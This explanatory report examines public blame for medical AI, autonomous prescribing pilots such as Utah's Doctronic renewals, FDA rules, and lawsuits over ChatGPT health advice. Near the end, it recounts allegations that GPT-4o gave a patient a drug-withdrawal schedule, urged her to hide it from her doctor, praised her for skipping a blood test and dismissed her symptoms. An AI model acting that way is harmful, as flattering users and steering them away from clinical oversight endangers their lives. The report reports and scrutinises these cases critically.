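Invention rose after the CT overdoses and fell after the jaw implants, although both injured patients and drew heavy publicity. One difference is that a remedy was closer for CT. Engineers could add dose alerts within a few years and already knew of a neglected low-radiation method. Galasso and Luo's theory predicts that fear will increase invention overall where products are much less safe than current science allows, and reduce it where safer designs are out of reach. Gene therapy in 2002 was closer to the second case, because nobody yet had a proven vector that would insert genes permanently without the risk of cancer.

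A second difference is whether a company could pass on the cost of making its product safer. Hospitals still needed scanners, so the makers could charge for safer ones. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and had no part in designing them, so it could neither make them safer nor profit from doing so, and leaving the market was the cheapest way to protect itself. Device companies facing mass litigation fell between these two cases. They postponed new products but kept working on safety, and returned when the litigation ended.

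None of these studies measures the effect of a single injury. The jaw implant lawsuits involved about 1,600 patients and their spouses, the first CT announcement concerned 206 people, and the typical mass litigation involved many more. The gene therapy estimate comes closest to testing the effect of a single death, but that effect cannot be separated from the effect of the cancers.

Patents are also a narrow measure of what an accident stops, because they record inventions that may never reach a patient. In the litigation study, new products fell by 40 percent, while the same companies' patenting did not fall and their safety patents increased. Patent counts alone would have suggested that the lawsuits did no damage. They also don't show clinical holds, since a company can file patents while its trial is suspended, or people who decide against volunteering for trials.

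This matters most for gene therapy, where the modest fall in patents could conceal a larger fall in treatment. Public institutes patented more after 2002, but universities usually depend on companies to pay for large trials, and companies withdrew. Hanna and colleagues' counts of trials come closer to measuring what patients lost, but neither series shows how many treatments the 1999 death delayed, or for how long.

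## Experiments on how people judge harm done by machines

Unlike patent counts, experiments on judgement can show whether people would have forgiven an injury more easily if a person had caused it. In a 2026 experiment, people were more willing to complain and sue over a medical error when AI had acted alone than when a doctor had. The gap was moderate, and smaller than the best-known earlier research might suggest.

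### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. In the other two, they guessed how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

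The model predicted more accurately than people in every experiment. People's predictions had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students, and 90 to 97 percent more for the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than participants who had not. This was true even among those who had seen it beat a human, though in one of the four experiments that tested this, the difference for that group could have been due to chance.

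Seeing the model make errors lowered people's confidence in it by 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The human forecaster usually made larger errors than the model, but seeing them clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four experiments.

Nobody was hurt in these experiments, and the bonuses were at most ten dollars. Participants seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's judgement rather than their own. Algorithm aversion may therefore be stronger in a doctor whose work the software would replace than in a patient choosing between the doctor and the software.

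### Resistance to medical AI

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that potential patients were less likely to use care provided by a machine than by a person, and would pay less for it. In one study, the researchers offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor was to make the diagnosis, compared with 26 percent when a computer was. Other experiments ranged from skin cancer screening to pacemaker surgery, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Andrea Bonezzi's joint research on consumers' receptivity to medical AI* (2019). The researchers mainly attributed the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient.

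Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had the same record. When the AI was known to be better, people chose the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had only ever claimed resistance with all else equal. A simple rule fits both positions. A patient chooses the machine if

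b × (A_machine − A_doctor) > r

A patient will choose the machine only if its accuracy exceeds the human provider's by more than r/b, where b is how much the patient values extra accuracy and r is how much the patient dislikes being treated by a machine. If the two are equally accurate, even a slight dislike is enough for the patient to choose the human.

Later work suggests that people often respond only slightly worse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. People responded worse to AI by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which puts the typical person judging AI at about the 42nd percentile of the comparison group. The gap was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. It was larger in transport and public safety, where mistakes can kill, so the average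 may understate resistance to AI in medicine.

Another pooled analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human and the task needs no personal treatment (MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*). They resisted AI for diagnosing skin cancer, although it performs at least as well as people.

Algorithm aversion sometimes reverses. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking* describes an experiment that was designed to bring out aversion and had its analysis fixed in advance. Participants instead gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and adding a human to the process did not make them rely on it more. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, an MIT Media Lab study, reports that 300 people could not reliably tell AI's medical answers from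 doctors' and rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy. Some of the resistance to AI advice is therefore probably a reaction to the label "AI" more than to the quality of the advice.

### The same injury with and without AI

The most direct test of blame comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*. They told 299 people, nearly all in Britain, about a hospital patient harmed after an error by AI, by a doctor, or by both together. People held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone. They were also more likely to say they would take legal action in that case than after a doctor's error, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

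A second experiment, with 602 people, varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Higher ratings mean a harsher reaction:

| Who handled the case | Hospital is responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor's review | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor making an independent assessment with AI's input | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
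| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

The difference in legal action between AI alone and a doctor alone was about 0.4 standard deviations, smaller than in the first experiment. Having a doctor check the AI's output afterwards did not reliably soften the reaction. Complaints and blame fell to about the level of a doctor's error only when the doctor had also assessed the patient independently. A hospital that uses doctors mainly to sign off AI decisions may therefore get little protection from public anger.

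These participants were judging the hospital. Someone can want to sue a hospital and still want it to keep using the software, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people would support a halt.

People's judgments of medical harm may depend more on whether the patient was warned of the risk than on whether a human or a machine was involved. *Is Consent-GPT valid* tested reactions to a surgical complication after a chatbot, a junior doctor or the surgeon had obtained the patient's consent. The 376 participants rated, from 0 to 100, how justified the patient would be in suing. When the patient had been warned about the complication, the median rating was 20 for the chatbot and 10 for either human. Without a warning, ratings rose sharply in all three cases, by far more than the difference between chatbot and human. Concealed risks also widened some of the halts in gene therapy.

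### Mock jurors and doctors who overrule AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on how jurors might judge a doctor's response to AI advice. The 2,000 American participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants thought doctors acted more reasonably when they accepted standard advice than when they rejected it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference.

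Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. All three groups showed the same basic pattern. On a seven-point scale, the Americans gave doctors who accepted standard advice 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. The German doctors judged the fictional doctor more leniently than either public sample did, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

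These results suggest that a doctor who overrules AI takes a legal risk, and studies of missed diagnoses show how large it can be. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When AI was not mentioned, 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient. The share was 50 percent when AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling jurors how often the AI's "all clear" results were wrong reduced the share to about a third.

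The order of work also affects how people judge a doctor's mistake. In a March 2026 study, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist had also read it before seeing the result, 53 percent thought so (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*), which was close to the share in cases without AI (AJMC, 2026).

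Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. If so, fear of lawsuits could turn a doctor's review into a formality.

### Human and automated drivers

Experiments on car crashes have compared blame for people and machines more often. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. Blame for the car or its maker averaged 76 on a 100-point scale when the machine drove alone, 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it, and 49 when the human was the main driver.

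The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too easy on faulty automation. The evidence for this is weaker than the early experiments suggest. Participants gave humans about 17 more points of blame than machines in the first two experiments, but fewer than 3 more in an experiment with 2,000 people.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found instead that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across situations of varying difficulty. Shared control may explain part of the disagreement, because a human in the car can draw blame away from the machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews the wider research and also finds mixed results that depend strongly on context.

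*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles* reports an experiment in which 396 participants shifted much of the blame for crashes to manufacturers and government when the cars were fully autonomous. More severe crashes increased only the blame on government. If the same is true in medicine, a death could put more pressure on a regulator to act than a minor injury would, even if people blamed the software equally for both.

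### How safe people want medical AI to be

Surveys seldom ask people to name an acceptable error rate, so they don't provide a rule such as "twice as safe as a doctor". The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which about 3,000 American adults each evaluated 12 imaginary medical visits (Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now*). Describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist raised the probability that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5 percent. Involving a clinician also raised it, so accuracy did not remove people's preference for a human.

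In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey of the public and health workers in Wales, some respondents wanted AI to be 100 percent accurate before doctors could use it, a standard that no doctor meets. Patients in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* preferred getting less accurate information about their surgery from a human doctor to getting much better information from an AI without a doctor. For them, r was larger than the gain in accuracy.

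Cancer patients are somewhat more open to AI. According to the review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, most wanted doctors to use it as an aid, but some would trust AI alone if it diagnosed more accurately.

Distrust of AI is partly distrust of the institutions that use it. In an American survey, 57.7 percent of adults had low trust that their health system would make sure an AI tool did not harm them (University of Michigan's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*). People who generally trusted their health system more were less worried about this.

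### From imagined cases to real halts

People are not always as cautious as they say. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* cites a KFF poll from about two years ago in which 17 percent of American adults said they used chatbots at least monthly for health information. Asking a chatbot a question is less risky than letting it prescribe a drug, so the poll is better evidence that people will consult AI than that they will let it decide.

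Distrust can also affect care. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports a 2026 experiment in which people described symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to AI instead of a doctor. Software that performs well on complete case notes might therefore make more mistakes with real patients.

Of all these participants, the German doctors were most like the people who halt technologies, since they played the role of court experts. But they judged a colleague's decision and could not suspend anything. Regulators also see evidence that mock jurors do not, such as how many patients were treated and how much harm doctors cause without AI.

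The stories also include the cause of the harm, which is often the hardest thing to establish. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had caused the patient's deterioration. In the medical cases, halts usually began when someone could rule out illness or chance as the cause, which can be difficult when software treats people who are already sick.

A moratorium also stops products that have hurt nobody. Dietvorst and colleagues measured trust only in the model that had made the mistakes, so their results cannot show whether an error by one company's program would reduce people's trust in another company's program. Researchers could test this by giving regulators and hospital boards a file on one death and asking what they would suspend. Different versions of the file would vary whether a clinician or software had caused the death and whether other products used the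 same model.

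## Medical AI that acts without a clinician: trials and pilots

Few medical AI systems act without a clinician's approval, and most of those do one narrow job. The best established systems screen for diabetic eye disease, and the FDA has allowed them since 2018. Utah has run a programme since January 2026 that is meant to let software renew prescriptions by itself, although doctors were still checking every renewal in July.

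### Diabetic eye screening

The FDA authorised Digital Diagnostics' retinal program, then called IDx-DR, in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abramoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the program on 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Staff at ten primary care clinics took the photographs after about four hours of training. The software then produced one of two results for each patient, either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

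The researchers compared the software's answers with those of expert readers who had more detailed images. Among the 819 patients they could analyse, the software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87 percent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90 percent).

The AI test missed 25 people with retinopathy. The trial compared diagnoses from a single visit, so it could not measure whether any of them later lost sight. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so the yearly test gives a second chance to find it. Without the AI, many patients would not have been tested. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months.

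The FDA has since cleared two more programs for the same task, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. In Europe, ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays that it judges normal, and DERM, a British program that checks photographs of skin lesions for cancer, received approval for autonomous use in 2025. All of these programs send suspicious cases to a specialist, so the main danger is that they miss a disease. Software that renews prescriptions can also injure patients directly, by keeping them on a drug that harms them.

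### How Utah's renewals work

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. Doctronic, which has run a health chatbot since 2023, and the office signed a contract for such a test in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The state announced the launch of the AI prescription-renewal programme on 6 January 2026 and called it the country's first state-approved programme of its kind (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

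Under the agreement, a Utah resident proves their identity and photographs the label of a medicine they already take. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

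The list of about 190 medicines included vitamin D, antihistamines, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. It also included flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

Doctors' review was to shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every case, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
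| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every case, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The software would act autonomously from phase two, because a doctor who reviews a case afterwards cannot stop the patient from collecting the drug. Nonalgorithmic reports that the thresholds apply to each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine groups. If the thresholds apply to those groups, the software could renew every type of drug alone only after doctors had checked at least 2,250 requests in advance.

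The agreement measures progress by how often the software approves requests and how often doctors agree with it, but it sets no score the software must reach. The state told doctors in April that phase two would begin only after phase one had shown "consistent safety". Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Utah can therefore halt the pilot more easily than FDA can halt a trial, but nobody fixed in advance what would trigger a halt.

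Cases reach a doctor in three ways. The software must pass on any request that is complex, falls outside its guidelines or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

### The licensing board's objection

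Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because doses may need changing and new drug interactions can appear. Without one, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

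The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Officials also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board could only advise, so the pilot continued. Perrone reported that the pilot was overseen by a panel of five AI specialists, none of whom was a doctor.

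The state did respond to one of the critics' main complaints, that the software could not see patients' medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to those records compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because many human prescribers also work without them. Emergency doctors and online clinics often lack a patient's history, and pharmacists in most states can issue a short emergency refill from dispensing records alone. Requiring access would also exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

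The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Old test results and notes also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. As a compromise, the office decided that Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined.

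The office justified this partly by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory tests. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which included levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests to set the dose. The same memorandum also proposed requiring recent laboratory results for patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a blood test for those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days for both groups and the removal of flecainide. Jaiswal and colleagues described the underlying problem in a JAMA Internal Medicine commentary, quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

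According to the State of Utah's undated slides, *Healthcare AI*, the office had removed one drug and clarified the process for others. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, but it could be extended once by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in November.

### Five months of results, and nine

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small. The percentages have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as outcomes per 1,000 requests:

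| Outcome | Reported rate | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of all requests | 720 |
| Doctor agreed with the renewal | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| Doctor wanted more information first | 9% of recommended renewals | 65 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor | 28% of all requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 69% of cases passed on | 193 |
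| Doctor thought it overcautious | 31% of cases passed on | 87 |

The 65 cases matter most for autonomy, because in phase two those patients would have received the drug before a doctor asked for, say, a laboratory result. These cases were not necessarily dangerous, since the state reported at about three months that the disagreements so far carried no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk and that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

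Other figures make the software look better. Doctronic advertises 99.2 percent agreement with doctors on treatment, but that figure comes from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care video appointments, which are a different task from renewing a blood pressure prescription. In that study, the software's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 percent of cases. The company's later figure of 97 percent comes from the pilot, but according to Fierce Healthcare, a recommendation counted as correct if either the first or the second doctor agreed with it, so the second review could only raise the score.

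Agreement is also weak evidence of safety because the reviewing doctors judged each case from what the software had collected. A doctor and the software could agree on a renewal that a missing blood test would have ruled out. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, which is encouraging about its reasoning but does not show that it collected the necessary information. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software can work safely on its own.

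By the end of September Doctronic had received 2,317 requests, and the software had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarised. That is about a quarter, far below the 72 percent in the May results. Many requests may fail before the software makes a recommendation, for example because the medicine is not on the list, which could explain the difference. In 13 of the renewals that reviewers checked, two doctors both disagreed with the software and raised safety concerns. If the reviewers checked only renewals that the software had completed, those 13 are more than 2 percent of the renewals checked.

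Doctronic's own doctors were the first to review its AI prescription renewals in Utah. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary from March, criticised the state for having no plan for an independent evaluation. Utah later began an independent evaluation, and by October ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's data.

### Who answers for a mistake

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue, and the doctor's insurer usually pays any damages. Utah's agreement with Doctronic keeps patients' right to sue but waives some other protections. The state will not discipline a clinician whose name appears on a renewal solely because they relied on the software. The software also does not have to keep a medical record for the patient, which could make it harder to prove what went wrong.

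The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that limited damages and sent disputes to private arbitration.

Doctronic states that the programme carries malpractice insurance (Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*). Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reported that the company called its AI policy the first of its kind. The agreement's list of obligations does not mention insurance, so the cover depends on the company. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether a company behind such software has a doctor's responsibility. She thought most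 of the listed medicines were low-risk and worried more about "scope creep", in which approval for one use leads quickly to others.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's programme has already widened. Legion Health has a pilot for psychiatric medicines, which carries a different risk because a patient who is becoming suicidal may not tell a chatbot. A separate 12-month test, described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), lets dental hygienists use AI to make some diagnoses from X-rays without a dentist. The hygienist is still a clinician, but has less training than a dentist.

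In October 2026 Utah approved software from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Writing a first prescription is a larger step than renewing one, because a renewal relies on a clinician having already examined the patient and chosen the drug, whereas the software must now make both judgements itself. Acne is a sensible place to start because a mistaken diagnosis is seldom dangerous, although some acne drugs can harm an unborn child.

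In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reports that the new pilots also include physical therapy after childbirth. Two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme, and there are about 40 further proposals, according to the state's slides. Arizona and Texas have created similar schemes, and Doctronic plans to expand to other states.

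### Penda Health: AI that advised clinicians

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of software that could only advise clinicians, who decided what to do. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi, Kenya. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, worked on the study with Penda. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the software. It read their notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation if it detected a possible mistake.

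Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The software prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, by the reviewers' standards.

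Patients did not clearly recover better. About 4 percent of each group later told researchers they were not feeling better, and the small difference between groups could have been due to chance. The study recorded 12 patient safety reports, and one patient died in each group. The investigators found no case in which the software's advice had actively caused harm.

One death in each arm is too few to show which arm was safer. Each arm had roughly 20,000 visits, and one death in that many visits is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 3,600, so the two arms could have had very different risks.

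The study cannot show whether autonomous software is safe either, because it had no arm in which the software decided alone. Clinicians could ignore bad suggestions, and the reviewers counted only the errors that remained after both had contributed, so the results indicate little about the software's own error rate. The clinicians also supplied the information the software worked from, including the results of physical examinations, whereas Doctronic's software has to get most of that information from the patient.

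### FDA's guidance of January 2026

FDA published a revised version of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* on the day Utah announced its pilot. The guidance explains which medical software counts as a device, and so falls under FDA's rules. A law of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
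- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

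A product like Penda's could therefore reach American doctors without FDA review. The exemption relies on doctors to catch mistakes, but a hurried doctor may accept a single recommendation without checking it. Makers of exempt software, unlike device makers, also have no duty to report injuries to the FDA, so harm from their products would be less likely to reach a court, as with the unpublished device reports that Galasso and Luo studied.

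Autonomous software does not qualify for the exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendation. Eye-screening programs also fail the first condition, and FDA has reviewed them before sale. Doctronic's renewals go to patients and pharmacies, so on a plain reading of the law FDA could treat the software as a device. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked for any. FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the main check on prescribing software in Utah is the state office that invited the company in.

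### Harms that the pilots could miss

Utah's pilot is too small to reveal rare injuries. If none of 600 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. At that rate, a common blood pressure tablet taken by millions of people would seriously injure thousands of them.

Injuries that also happen under ordinary care are harder still to detect. People who take apixaban for an irregular heartbeat have major bleeds at a rate of about 2 percent a year, even when doctors prescribe it properly. If 60 of the pilot's patients renewed a blood thinner for six months, about 0.6 major bleeds would be expected under normal care and 1.2 if the software doubled the risk, so one bleed would be consistent with either. The agreement does not provide for a comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way, and the state acknowledges in its memorandum that people who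 choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

Some harms would appear only after the pilot ended. Too high a dose of levothyroxine can weaken bones over years. A renewal may also replace a visit at which a doctor would have noticed a new illness, and hardly anyone would trace a late cancer diagnosis to a refill. Doctronic must report injuries it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital two months later may have no reason to tell the company. The eye screening trial had the same limit, since a patient with missed disease might lose sight long after the researchers finished.

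The pilot's later phases are also poorly suited to catching a correlated failure, in which one fault affects many patients who rely on the same software. If an update caused a wrong renewal in one case per 1,000 and the service handled 10,000 renewals a month, about ten patients would receive the wrong drug or dose each month. Doctors reviewing a random 5 percent of cases, the lower limit for phase three, would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the ten in a given month. Even if a doctor reviewed one of these cases, they could recognise the mistake only if the file contained the information that exposed it.

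## Deaths and injuries blamed on AI, and what was halted

The gravest harms that patients and families have blamed on medical advice from AI involve ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, rather than pilots like Utah's. ChatGPT answers health questions without any regulator's approval as a medical product. In 2026, a man who had nearly died sued OpenAI, as did the parents of a woman who had died. Either case might have set back medical AI as Jesse Gelsinger's death set back gene therapy, but by the end of October neither had stopped people from asking ChatGPT about their health.

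### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). In 2025 he had asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about bouts of dizziness and swings in his blood pressure. He alleges that it recommended extreme rest in a recliner and told him the dizziness would become urgent only after eight to ten episodes (Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

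Long rest slows the blood in the legs, where clots can form, break loose and block the arteries of the lungs, a condition called pulmonary embolism. Winters told the chatbot that his groin was tender, which can be a sign of a clot, and it answered that this was "not something dangerous". On 13 July 2025 he had a massive embolism, with clots in both lungs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. He survived but lost his job.

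Winters blames ChatGPT both for causing the embolism and for delaying its treatment, and these claims need different proof. The Next Web reported that his doctors thought lying still had probably made the embolism worse, while Hansen wrote that one of them allegedly said lying still was the cause. Winters says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks before the emergency, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers. If the clots were there that early, the delay is the stronger claim, and a jury would have to decide whether he would have seen a doctor if he had never used ChatGPT. He alleges that ChatGPT suggested seeing a doctor only in one of their first conversations.

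OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, and that attributing people's medical decisions to chatbots alone oversimplifies the issue. Winters wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users upload their medical records, until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026, six months after his embolism. Hansen cites research in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies. This research is relevant to the request for a halt but does not show what GPT-4o got wrong in 2025.

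### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy from the age of 14 and took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. After Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was slowing her speech and would spoil her interviews. According to her parents' account in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), GPT-4o gave her a schedule on 16 January 2026 for cutting the dose to zero in about 25 days. They say that before a doctor's appointment on 29 January it advised her not to mention the plan, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have revealed it.

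Reporters from The New York Times read more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026). Within days of starting the reduction, she described confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her earlier seizures, which the chatbot attributed to her brain adjusting. The reporters counted at least 158 times she expressed concern. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not (WPXI, *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death*, 2026). She died around 12 February.

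The medical examiner found that Wan had died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), a diagnosis given when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and an autopsy finds no other cause. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lowest level in the laboratory's normal range. This low level shows that she had almost stopped taking the drug. Uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk for SUDEP, but people also die this way on full treatment, so she might have died even if she had kept taking it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, went further than the medical examiner and wrote that Wan died of a seizure.

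Stopping a drug that worked, with no doctor to reverse the decision when the seizures returned, was probably more dangerous than the speed of the original schedule. The drug's American label recommends taking at least two weeks to stop, cutting the dose by about half each week, so the 25-day schedule was within the guidance. The parents allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. Wan's epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take her off the drug.

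OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she died, but had announced the retirement in January and gave low use as the reason. The removal cannot have been a response to her death, because nobody found her until 14 February.

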